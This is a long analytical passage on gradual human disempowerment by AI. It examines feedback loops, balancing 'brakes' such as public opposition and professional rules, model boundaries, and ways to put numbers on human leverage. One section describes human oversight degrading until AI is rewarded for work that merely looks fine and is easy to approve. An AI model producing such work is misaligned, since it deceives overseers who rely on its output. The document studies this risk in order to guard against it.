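People might gain influence if everyone had an AI adviser that told them the truth and acted in their interests. The adviser could read a proposed law, explain how it would affect them and negotiate for them. Davidson thinks this could fix many of the problems with oversight. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates for people, but they and Davidson disagree about whether that would be enough.

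But companies and governments would have AI too, and could pay for more of it. Today a large company can hire better lawyers than most people can, but its lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent sometimes beats them. An individual with a cheap AI system might have much less chance against a company with the best one. The company's systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AI advisers would work for people who want different things.

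A government could narrow the gap by giving every citizen an equally capable AI representative and limiting what companies may use. But in the public-finance loop, governments lose the incentive to take such steps, so citizens are in a better position to demand them while the state still needs their work and taxes. Researchers could start testing now how much a weaker adviser would help, by having AI systems of unequal ability bargain for different clients and measuring how much worse the clients with the weaker systems do.

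## Balancing loops and why maps leave them out

Nearly all the loops through jobs, taxes and culture amplify a loss of human influence. A map with only reinforcing loops can predict only runaway change, even if the evidence for each arrow is good. If x is the influence people have lost and g is the strength of the reinforcing loops, then x' = gx. With g at 10% a year, the loss doubles about every seven years, and no term in the equation slows it. Delegation can't exceed 100%, but that limit stops the loss only when people have no influence left.

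A balancing loop of strength b changes the equation to x' = (g − b)x. If b is 4%, the loss still grows but takes nearly twelve years to double. If b is 12%, the loss shrinks by 2% a year. The causal loop diagram looks the same in both cases because its signs show only the direction of each effect. So critics who point to a missing balancing loop have shown that the map is incomplete, but they still have to show that the loop is strong enough to matter.

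### Why the brakes go missing

Someone who wants to explain how AI could harm people usually starts with AI and follows the arrows to the harm. A law people might pass in response is not a step on that path, so it is easy to leave out. For example, *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, describes a loop in which AI firms reinvest their profits in more sophisticated models, which leads to more consumption and damage. A fuller map would add things that could slow this loop, such as rising electricity prices and local opposition to data centres.

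Reinforcing loops also tend to depend on incentives that already exist, such as saving on wages, while many balancing loops depend on actions nobody has taken yet. Leaving out a law because it hasn't been written yet amounts to assuming that people will never respond, even if it may seem cautious. Jedlička points to a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama that explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" to AI's self-improvement apart from limited resources. Jedlička blames this kind of assumption on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The historian Alex Roland instead describes an invention as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

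Predictions can also change what people do. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A convincing warning about disempowerment could instead lead people to prevent it. Someone who wants to reassure people can also draw a one-sided map, by including many balancing loops without evidence that any of them works.

### Six possible brakes

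A balancing loop needs a sensor, which shows the problem to people who can act, and a response that reduces the problem. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Loop | Sensor | Response | Delay | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors restore checking | Complaints, accidents, tests without AI | People check the work or take it back | Weeks to years | People may not notice the errors |
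| Scarce skills earn more | Pay and unfilled jobs | More people train | Often five years or more | Firms may no longer need the skill |
| New tasks for people | Cheap labour | Firms create work that people do better | Years to decades | AI may learn the new tasks too |
| Falling wages reduce demand | Sales | Firms invest less in AI | Months to years | Owners or governments may spend instead |
| Public opposition | Polls, protests, elections | Governments restrict AI | Years | Lobbying and rivalry between countries |
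| Professional rules | Quality of work, audits | Professions demand proof of competence | Months to years | Each rule covers only one profession |

### Errors that restore checking

Some firms have reversed automation after it went badly. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said quality had suffered, and the firm began hiring people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them within about a month. Its staff union had challenged the cuts and reported that call volumes were rising.

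Customer service has a good sensor, because customers complain. The accountants at AccComp had none while their software worked, and managers made training compulsory only after the software was gone. *AI as Teammate* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of deskilling in medical training, describing it as easy to detect, because trainees do worse in assessments, and in principle simple to reverse by bringing back the practice. But detecting it requires testing people without AI, which few offices do.

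When AI makes fewer mistakes, people get fewer reminders to check it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether its human supervisor catches them. If the supervisor misses too many, the organization can order a break or retraining before a real error gets through.

### Pay, new tasks and spending

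The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. When automation gets ahead, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines. This makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable, so the two can stay in balance. But if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly offset automation in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but have fallen behind since the late 1980s.

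AI would weaken this balancing loop if it could learn a new task as quickly as a person. Even if the loop still worked, it might not protect people's leverage. Firms that keep workers only because their labor has become cheap would lose little if those workers went on strike.

Scarcity works in the opposite direction. If firms stop training juniors, experts eventually become rare and their pay rises, which encourages more people to train. But pay rises only once the shortage has begun, and the new recruits then need years to become experts. Higher pay also gives firms a stronger reason to automate the skill, so scarcity can speed up delegation as well as slow it down.

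Falling demand probably slows automation less than it appears to. Workers who lose their wages buy less, so firms overall sell less. But a firm that dismisses staff saves all their wages and loses only what they used to spend on its own products. If it saves $1 million and its staff used to spend 1% of their pay on its goods, it loses $10,000 in sales. No single firm therefore has much reason to stop automating, even if firms as a group would sell more by stopping. A slump might even push them to automate faster to cut costs.

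### Public opposition and law

In a September poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both parties think it is developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. About eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

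The link from opinion to law is less reliable. In the same poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, which makes it harder for voters to express their concern by changing the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. It also reports that data centres have become prominent in major election races, which gives opponents a more concrete issue to vote on.

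This loop can act as a brake only if opposition also grows as people delegate more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, a change small enough to be chance. Young adults' views have shifted much more. According to Gallup, 47% of 18- to 29-year-olds now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024.

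Law is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it didn't enter into force until August 2024, and many of its duties were set to apply later. ChatGPT came out in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of AI that the original proposal had hardly considered.

### Professional rules

A profession can change its own rules faster than a parliament can pass a law. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. The committee argues in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. It therefore limited each author to five papers and required authors to put their names on their submissions,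 which are now public.

Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

STOC now lists 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. There might have been even more without the cap, which limits the number of papers per author but not the number of authors. The video may do more for quality, since it tests whether authors understand their work. How well it does that will be clearer after the committee announces its decisions in February 2027.

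CVPR, a computer vision conference, limits newcomers more tightly. An author can submit only one paper on which no author has a qualifying publication record. But professional rules can also loosen. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, explain that authors may now use it if they disclose it properly and take full responsibility for the work.

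None of these conferences requires anyone to practise without AI. Among the examples in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, nuclear power comes closest to having such a rule. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. All operators also take a test every year and practise responding to abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary.

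Aviation shows how a weaker rule can fail. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, but how much they fly by hand in between is largely up to them and their airlines. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because pilots who always use automation don't reinforce their manual skills. Government auditors found in 2016 that the agency, which had not set up a way to check whether this was happening, was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

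### When a response comes too late

In an invented example, 100 unsafe AI systems are in use, and their number grows by 5% a month. Once a law is in force, inspectors can shut down ten a month. They can reduce the number only if fewer than ten new ones appear each month, so there must be fewer than 200 systems when they start.

| Delay before inspections | Unsafe systems by then | Growth per month | Time to shut them all down |
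| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 5 | 14 months |
| 6 months | 135 | 6.7 | 22 months |
| 12 months | 182 | 9.1 | 48 months |
| 18 months | 246 | 12.3 | Never |

The number reaches 200 after about 14 months. If the inspectors had started at once, they would have finished by then, but starting at 18 months is too late even to stop the growth.

In general, the latest time the inspectors can start is ln(R/gP)/g, where P is the number at the start, g is its growth rate and R is the number they can shut down each month. Doubling the number of inspectors moves this deadline from 14 months to 28. Halving the growth rate moves it to 55 months, because the number grows more slowly and the inspectors can also cope with a larger number. *Leverage Points* quotes Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, as likewise seeing more leverage in slowing a system down than in wishing that delays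 would go away.

The inspectors face a deadline because their capacity is fixed. If AI tools let them shut down 6% of unsafe systems a month, however many there were, they could start late and still bring the problem under control, though the delay would harm more people.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI down for the same reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives better security and alignment as the reasons and states that no incident prompted the delay.

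Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company could give up much of its lead while hardly slowing the arrival of dangerous AI.

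Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Each wait would weaken the reinforcing loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimates that this policy would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it applied throughout.

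*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It also finds that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. Both delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since all these figures come from one group's model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

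One company's caution would matter more if others copied it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. This would slow the competition loop, but the evidence is an executive's account of his own company. Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

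### Does AI weaken the brakes themselves?

In a disempowerment spiral, people lose the skill and influence they need to correct problems, so the balancing loops weaken just as people need them more. The union at the Commonwealth Bank could challenge the job cuts partly because the bank still needed people to answer calls. If the voice bot had worked well, the union would have had much less bargaining power.

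Mitchell and colleagues make the argument about skill, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise AI agents do less of the work themselves, get tired of approving routine steps and become worse at spotting mistakes. Their approval may then affect the AI too, since companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate it:

careless approval → (+) reward for work that looks fine → (+) work that is easy to approve → (+) careless approval

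Human feedback is supposed to be a balancing loop that corrects the AI, but here it has become a reinforcing one. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, supported by evidence about separate links. Many people seem to worry about something similar. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of risk scenarios for AI agents at work, 1,420 of the scenarios (17%) describe workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent does. The scenarios describe what could go wrong, so the 17% doesn't measure how often workers actually stop checking.

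A simulation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* shows how an organization could lose this ability without anyone being careless. Managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and count the full cost of errors, but practice is expensive, so the better their automated checker is, the less practice they keep.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
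| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the better checker, staff are almost helpless when it fails, but they recover most of the difference with training and practice. Over the long run, the organization misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weaker checker. It may therefore be reasonable to give up some ability to correct mistakes in order to make fewer of them, but not if errors are more common when the checker is down, or if even one of them could do permanent damage.

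The organization can also pay to keep its staff able to catch at least half of errors without the checker, which would raise its costs by about 15%. It would have to build up extra ability in advance. If staff lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with about 37% more ability than the minimum to stay above it until the training takes effect.

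Some balancing loops require much less skill from people. A customer can complain about a useless chatbot without knowing how it works, and a voter can oppose a data centre without being able to check AI's code. The polls suggest that widespread use of AI hasn't stopped people from worrying about it. Governments ignored majorities long before AI, so the government's reluctance to slow AI down isn't good evidence that AI has already taken away people's influence.

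People can sometimes expand their capacity to correct things, too. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8%, but the number of reviewers more than doubled after ICLR introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. According to STOC, ICLR's submissions have since grown from about 12,000 to 60,000 in two years, which will put much more strain on both groups.

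Mitchell and colleagues respond to the common objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that someone using a search engine can judge the results before acting on them, while someone supervising an agent has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. Heydari allows that people may get better at supervising AI even as they lose practice at the work itself, which is a stronger reason for hope.

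Researchers could test the claim by planting the same errors in organizations that delegate different amounts and measuring how long each takes to find and fix them. They would also need to repeat the test over several years, because organizations that were already bad at catching errors may have been the first to delegate.

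## What the model includes and what it takes as given

The model boundary separates what a model explains from what it takes as given and what it leaves out. Leaving a law or a protest out of a map, for example, is a choice about the boundary. Modellers record these choices in a boundary chart with three columns. The first lists endogenous variables, which change because of other variables in the model. The second lists exogenous variables, which affect the model but are not affected by it. The third lists what the modeller knows to be missing.

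What a model includes can determine its result. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) gives the example of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that the economist William Nordhaus used to argue for low carbon taxes. In the first version, 36% of carbon dioxide emissions never reached the atmosphere, and they vanished because the model had no oceans or forests to hold the carbon. Real oceans and plants fill up and release some of their carbon. When Tom Fiddaman corrected for this, the same emissions produced more warming, which weakens the case for a low tax.

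Fiddaman's correction was in effect a boundary adequacy test, in which modellers bring an outside factor into the model and run it again to see whether the conclusion changes. *Model validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) groups this test with others that use a model's behaviour to find faults in its structure. Modellers should run these tests before comparing the output with real data, because a faulty model can match the data for the wrong reasons. Barlas also defines validity as usefulness for a purpose, so a boundary may be adequate for one question but not for another. According to Sterman, results usually depend far more on the boundary than on the exact parameter values, yet modellers rarely test the boundary.

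### A simulation of AI and jobs

Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, used a system dynamics model of Australia to ask whether AI could start a self-reinforcing recession, in which AI replaces workers, households spend less, and firms sell less and cut more jobs. In the model, capital per worker, which includes AI, grows by a fixed percentage each year. This growth leaves more people unemployed or working fewer hours than they want, which lowers incomes. It also raises productivity, which lowers prices. Consumption depends on both incomes and prices.

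The baseline uses the historical growth rate of capital per worker, 1.8% a year, and three scenarios use faster rates to represent AI. The table gives the median difference from the baseline in mid-2050 across 200 runs with different parameter values.

| Growth of capital per worker | People without enough work | Income per person | Consumption per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% a year | +37% | −13% | −8% |
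| 7% a year | +98% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% a year | +137% | −32% | −28% |

Occhipinti and colleagues also varied job creation from half to 12 times its historical rate. When capital grew slowly, extra jobs were enough to prevent a fall in consumption. When capital grew by 7% a year and job creation was six times its historical rate, consumption first rose above the baseline and later fell below it. They used capital growth of 11% a year to represent AI taking over a quarter of current work. In that case, job creation would have to increase 10.8-fold to prevent a decline in consumption over 20 years.

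Nothing in the model depends on consumption, so when people spend less, firms neither cut jobs nor buy less AI. The model therefore can't produce a self-reinforcing recession, although they conclude that there may be a threshold beyond which one occurs. The threshold they report is only the point at which consumption drops below the baseline. *The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, includes the missing link in a causal loop diagram, where falling demand shrinks the job market further.

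The model's boundary also explains much of the fall in consumption. Income in the model depends only on how many people work and what they earn, so it excludes extra profits from AI, although somebody would receive them. Prices can fall by at most 20%, and in the main setting this affects only half of people's income, so lower prices can raise purchasing power by at most 11% (1/0.9). If income falls more than 10% below its starting level, consumption must also fall, however productive AI becomes. The 200 runs varied four parameters but kept the same boundary, so the reported ranges understate the real uncertainty.

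### Nine loops and no brakes

*Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* has a much wider boundary. This post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, summarizes a 2025 working paper by Jaffar Humayoon and is not the Commission's own analysis.

In the first of the model's nine loops, firms automate, wages and spending fall, and firms automate further to protect their revenue. Households then borrow to get by and eventually default, so banks lend less. Governments lose tax revenue and skilled staff, while countries without their own AI pay more and more to foreign suppliers. One loop concerns schools that teach routine work, another the loss of entry-level jobs, and a third energy costs. In another, governments focus on retraining and safety frameworks while incomes keep falling. The remaining one is the state in which the others run at once and each uses up what people need to stop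 the rest, which Humayoon acknowledges isn't a loop in the same sense.

Humayoon divides the decline into six stages and argues that governments should act in the second, when the problem is visible but they can still afford to respond. They would use AI's productivity gains to set up a fund, because falling wages and spending would later shrink the tax base needed for any rescue. This assumes that taxes fall mainly on wages and consumption. Humayoon also recommends moving taxes toward capital, which would weaken the loop that makes acting early urgent.

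All the loops make things worse. None includes new kinds of work, cheaper goods or voters who force a change of policy. In the energy loop, higher costs push firms to automate more, but more expensive electricity should also raise the cost of running AI, which would slow automation. Governments appear in the map only as part of the problem. The remedies come from outside it, so nobody can use the map to judge how likely governments are to act in time. Futurium lists indicators to watch, such as wages as a share of output, but gives no data for them and offers the mathematics only on request.

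### Five boundaries compared

| Model | Endogenous | Exogenous | Excluded | What follows from the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and Vishnoi | One person's skill and delegation | The AI's skill | Employers, wages, rivals | AI never improves |
| Caosun and Aral | One worker's skill, AI use and output | What the AI contributes, how much the decision-maker values the future | Hiring, new skills, rivals | The tool is the same for a whole career |
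| Accounting-firm map | Skill, reliance, complacency, training | Tax law, software reliability, professional standards | Rival firms, the decision to drop the software | Competition never stops the firm from training |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Lack of work, income, prices, consumption | Growth of capital per worker, job creation | AI profits, government decisions | Low spending never costs jobs |
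| Futurium | Wages, debt, tax revenue, public services | AI's growing capacity, remedies | New kinds of work, voters' response | Nothing inside stops the decline |

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the woman with skill 0.4 could safely delegate 20% of her work to an AI whose skill stayed at 0.5. If a new version raises the AI's skill to 0.8 on her first day, she can safely delegate no more than 11%, so she ends up with no skill if she still delegates 20%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone with less than perfect skill who delegates any work would lose all their skill if the AI were skilled enough. Whether she keeps her skill therefore depends on whether she or the AI improves faster, which the model leaves out because it holds the AI's skill fixed.

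Caosun and Aral acknowledge that treating the AI tool as fixed may understate the problem. People often check a new system carefully at first and later accept whatever it produces, so their judgment contributes less over time. But in the earlier example, a better tool turned a long-run loss of output into a gain, even as the worker's skill fell further. Adding AI progress to the model can therefore reverse its conclusion about output while strengthening its conclusion about skill.

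### Where AI progress comes from

Most of these models treat AI progress as an input. For example, Futurium's *Seven Feedback Loops*, a map of economic risks, starts from an "AI productivity explosion" and traces its effects. If progress is an input, nothing people do in the model can slow it. That is reasonable in a model of one accounting firm, whose choices hardly affect what AI companies build, but much less so in a model of the United States or the world, where sales, interest rates and regulation affect how much those companies invest.

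Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a paper that estimates capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. In the paper's model, AI firms invest more when productivity booms. Explaining one variable often means taking another as given, and here the booms are inputs and investors require the same return however much the firms spend.

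If investment responds to other variables in the model, disempowerment could happen faster, if AI companies reinvest what they earn from delegation, or slower, if unemployment cuts their sales. Including only one of these loops largely determines which result the model shows.

### Whether governments react, and over how many years

A model can treat policy as a scenario, by assuming that a government creates a certain number of jobs, or as a response that grows with the problem. Suppose that AI displaces 100,000 workers a year in some country and 60,000 of them find new work. The number of displaced people without jobs, U, then grows by 40,000 a year. If the government finds work each year for a fraction r of them, the equation becomes:

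U' = 40,000 − rU

| Years | No response | Weak response (r = 2%) | Strong response (r = 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 200,000 | 190,000 | 157,000 |
| 25 | 1,000,000 | 787,000 | 367,000 |
| 50 | 2,000,000 | 1,264,000 | 397,000 |

Even the strong response makes only a modest difference over five years, so a modeller could leave it out. Over 50 years, however, it determines whether unemployment keeps climbing or levels off at 400,000. In the boundary test, unemployment rises over every horizon with or without the response, but it rises without limit only if r is zero.

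*Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect a weak response. Households that fear for their jobs may save a stimulus payment, and firms that expect low sales may not invest even when interest rates fall. These are good reasons to give r a low value, but leaving policy out of the model sets r to zero.

A short horizon can also hide the harm. In Caosun and Aral's example, output stays above its old level for about seven years before falling below it, so AI adoption would look like a success in a five-year model. A long horizon makes it harder to take anything as given, because almost everything that is fixed today can change. Humayoon expects a redesign of education to take 8 to 15 years, so a five-year model can treat the education system as fixed, but a 50-year model needs to include the redesign.

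Long runs also take a model into conditions that its equations were not based on. In the Australian simulation's fastest scenario, capital per worker reaches four times its starting level after about 14 years. Further growth then no longer speeds up the loss of work, because the curve linking the two is flat above that level. Occhipinti and colleagues cite no data for the flat part of the curve, which the model uses for almost half of the 27-year run.

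### One country or several

In the Australian model, a rule that slowed the growth of capital per worker from 7% to 4% a year would cut the increase in people without enough work from 98% to 37%. But Occhipinti and colleagues point out that countries that depend on exports may have to adopt AI to stay competitive. If the rule caused Australian firms to lose orders to foreign rivals, it would eliminate some jobs while saving others.

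A one-country model can also miss losses abroad. Companies in rich countries have moved much of their accounting, customer support and IT work to countries such as India and the Philippines. If they use AI to bring this work back, a model of the rich country shows lower costs but few lost jobs, because the workers who lose their jobs live outside its boundary.

Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* includes a foreign competitor in its model of the United States. In its simulations, the expansion of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek may raise US unemployment to 6.5% if the government does not intervene. To study gradual disempowerment, a modeller would need governments on both sides that react to each other. A model with one government cannot represent how rivalry could stop each side from regulating AI, or how an agreement between them could remove that obstacle.

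### How wide is wide enough?

Sterman describes two opposite mistakes in models of minerals. Some economists left out the feedback loop from depletion and assumed that higher prices would always lead firms to find more. Some geologists divided the known amount by current use, which left out the feedback loop from prices to exploration and substitutes. Critics found the same omission in World3.

A model that includes both loops can still give a wrong forecast. Sterman used US oil production to illustrate such a model. Production had peaked in 1970 and was still falling in 2002, but it passed the old peak in 2018, after drillers had learned to extract oil from shale.

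Models that include many variables are also hard to test. Occhipinti and colleagues needed 900 runs to try every combination of 30 values for capital growth and 30 for job creation. Testing four inputs this way would take 810,000 runs, and a map with nine loops has dozens of uncertain links. Computers can sample the combinations, but without data on the links, many of them will look equally plausible. A critic can then get almost any result by changing the strength of a few links, and nobody can show which version is wrong.

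Forrester, quoted in Richardson (2010), advises looking for the smallest number of components that can generate the behaviour being studied. RealKM's *The Process of Modeling* similarly recommends starting with a narrow boundary and widening it as other people ask for more. This advice is incomplete for models of disempowerment, because the smallest model that generates a decline will usually have no balancing loops to slow it.

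A workable rule is to write down the conclusion first, build the smallest model that produces it, and then list the outside factors that could overturn it. The modeller should add, one at a time, each factor that would react to the decline within the period the model covers, and test it at a weak and a strong setting. If the conclusion holds at both settings, the modeller can leave the factor out and note it in the boundary chart. If the conclusion changes, the factor has to stay in, even if nobody knows its strength, and the modeller should report the strength at which the conclusion changes. In the unemployment example, the modeller would report that the number of displaced people without jobs will eventually pass 500,000 unless the government finds work for at least 8% of them a year.

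## Giving numbers to human leverage and institutional competence

Leverage, competence and trust are soft variables, meaning that they have causal effects but no agreed unit or data series. A modeller who includes one has to invent a scale for it, but leaving it out amounts to setting its effect to zero. Forrester argued in 1961 for including such variables, because zero is "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". Sterman agrees, but adds that modellers must then test how much their results depend on the guess.

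A guessed effect can be further from the truth than zero, even though Forrester's argument shows that zero is wrong. If a government becomes 1% less attentive to citizens when they lose a tenth of their leverage, a model without that link is off by one percentage point, while a model that assumes 5% is off by four. Critics made a related charge against Forrester's own world model, calling it "measurement without data".

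Some soft variables become measurable once people care about them. Sterman points out that national income accounts were created within living memory. After a system dynamics project on car leasing, General Motors began surveying how buyers choose between new cars and good used ones, which it had treated as separate markets.

### From a word to a curve

*Model Building with Soft Variables* (Hayward, Jeffs and colleagues, 2014) sets out a procedure for giving numbers to variables that are hard to measure. It tries the procedure on an older model of riots in three US cities in the 1960s, which treated rioting as an infection that rioters pass on, and adds variables such as rioters' enthusiasm and public sympathy. Before giving a variable numbers, the modeller asks whether it is one thing or several, and whether cases can be ranked from less to more. Human leverage fails the second test because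 it is unclear whether people who can vote but have no work have more of it than people who work but can't vote, so a modeller should split it into parts.

A variable that passes gets a scale, often from 0 to 1. Describing several points on the scale helps different people score the same case alike. Here is an invented scale for a firm's dependence on its staff:

| Score | What would happen if all staff stopped work for a month |
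| --- | --- |
| 1 | The firm would produce nothing |
| 0.5 | It would produce half its usual output |
| 0.1 | It would lose a tenth of its output, mostly unusual orders |
| 0 | Customers would notice no difference |

These scores measure the share of output lost, so a score of 0.5 means half as much loss as a score of 1. Many other scales only rank cases. If 0.5 just means "moderate", it is higher than 0.25 but not necessarily twice as high, and an average of such scores has no clear meaning.

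Another way to get a scale is to set the value in a reference year to 1. If workers received 60% of income in that year and receive 54% now, the score is 0.9. The documentation for the modelling software Vensim recommends dividing by a normal value because the rest of the model then works in any units. The danger is that 1 looks healthy even if people had little influence in the reference year.

The modeller then has to decide how the variable affects others. MIT's *Guided Study Program in System Dynamics* (1999) teaches students to draw this as a curve, with the cause on the horizontal axis and its effect on the vertical one. If both are measured relative to their normal levels, the curve has to pass through (1, 1), because a cause at its normal level should change nothing. The modeller also has to justify the curve's end points and shape.

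Take the effect of labour leverage on a government's attention to citizens. Governments look after children and pensioners, who do little paid work, so suppose that attention would fall to 0.4 if labour leverage disappeared. This end point is a guess, and it may be too high, since pensioners also vote. If leverage falls by 0.02 a year, three curves with the same end points give these results:

| Shape of the curve | Attention when half the leverage is gone | Years until attention falls to 0.8 |
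| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention falls fastest at first | 0.55 | 9 |
| Straight line | 0.70 | 17 |
| Attention falls fastest at the end | 0.85 | 29 |

This is a simple sensitivity test. Attention falls with every curve, so the modeller can report the fall, but its date depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured. With the third curve, losing the first tenth of leverage lowers attention by less than 1%, so people would get hardly any warning.

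### Asking experts for the shape

Where data are missing, modellers can ask people who know the system. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation to Improve Mental and Formal Models* (Ford and Sterman, 1997) describes how to do this one curve at a time. The facilitator defines the two variables that the curve relates and works through an example from another field. Each expert then pictures the process, makes notes on what happens, writes down the points she is sure of with her reasons, and connects those points with a curve. The experts compare drawings only after they have finished, and the facilitator does not push them to agree.

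Ford and Sterman tried this on a computer-chip project, where seven workshops of about 45 minutes produced 23 estimates. In one workshop, a marketing representative thought designers could do most of their work after receiving a little of the product's specification, while the designer thought they needed about half of it to do any significant work. The discussion helped explain earlier conflicts between the two groups, and the modellers used differences like this one to choose the ranges for their sensitivity tests.

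A union official and a personnel manager could draw curves for a strike in the same way. But the chip experts were describing work they had done for years, while nobody has lived in a country whose government needs no workers. Experts can therefore draw the part of the curve near 1 from experience, but they have to guess the part near zero, which matters most for gradual disempowerment.

### Five kinds of leverage

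Human leverage can be split by what people could withhold.

| Part | What people could withhold | Available data | What the data miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | Work | Labour's share of income | How much output would stop |
| Tax | Taxes on their earnings | Wage taxes as a share of revenue | Whether the state could tax something else |
| Electoral | Votes | Turnout, ratings of elections | Whether policy follows the vote |
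| Consumer | Spending | Household spending as a share of output | Whose spending it is |
| Coercive | Service as soldiers and police | Size of the armed forces | Whether refusal would stop the use of force |

Labour has the best data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. For the economy as a whole, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of income. A modeller who switched from the first series to the second would introduce a false drop of about three percentage points.

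Both series show that labour's share is low, but the explanations for it differ. The global share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, according to International Labour Organization figures in Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. Almost half of the fall came in the pandemic years 2020–2022, before most firms had used generative AI.

Labour's share also measures what workers receive, which can differ from what firms would lose without them. Air traffic controllers' pay is tiny compared with airlines' revenue, but few planes could fly if all the controllers walked out. The output lost in strikes would be a more direct measure of leverage. It would probably overstate the leverage of workers in general, because people are more likely to strike when they expect a strike to do damage.

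The share of government revenue that comes from taxing work is easy to estimate roughly. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes brought in about 49% of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about 35%. The share from work is somewhat below the combined 84%, because people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains.

The leverage people get from voting is harder to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as the way people enforce their goals on a government, which loses power if it pursues other goals. Turnout measures how many people vote but not whether their votes influence policy. Every few years, researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of public opinion with policy to see whether policy follows majority opinion less often.

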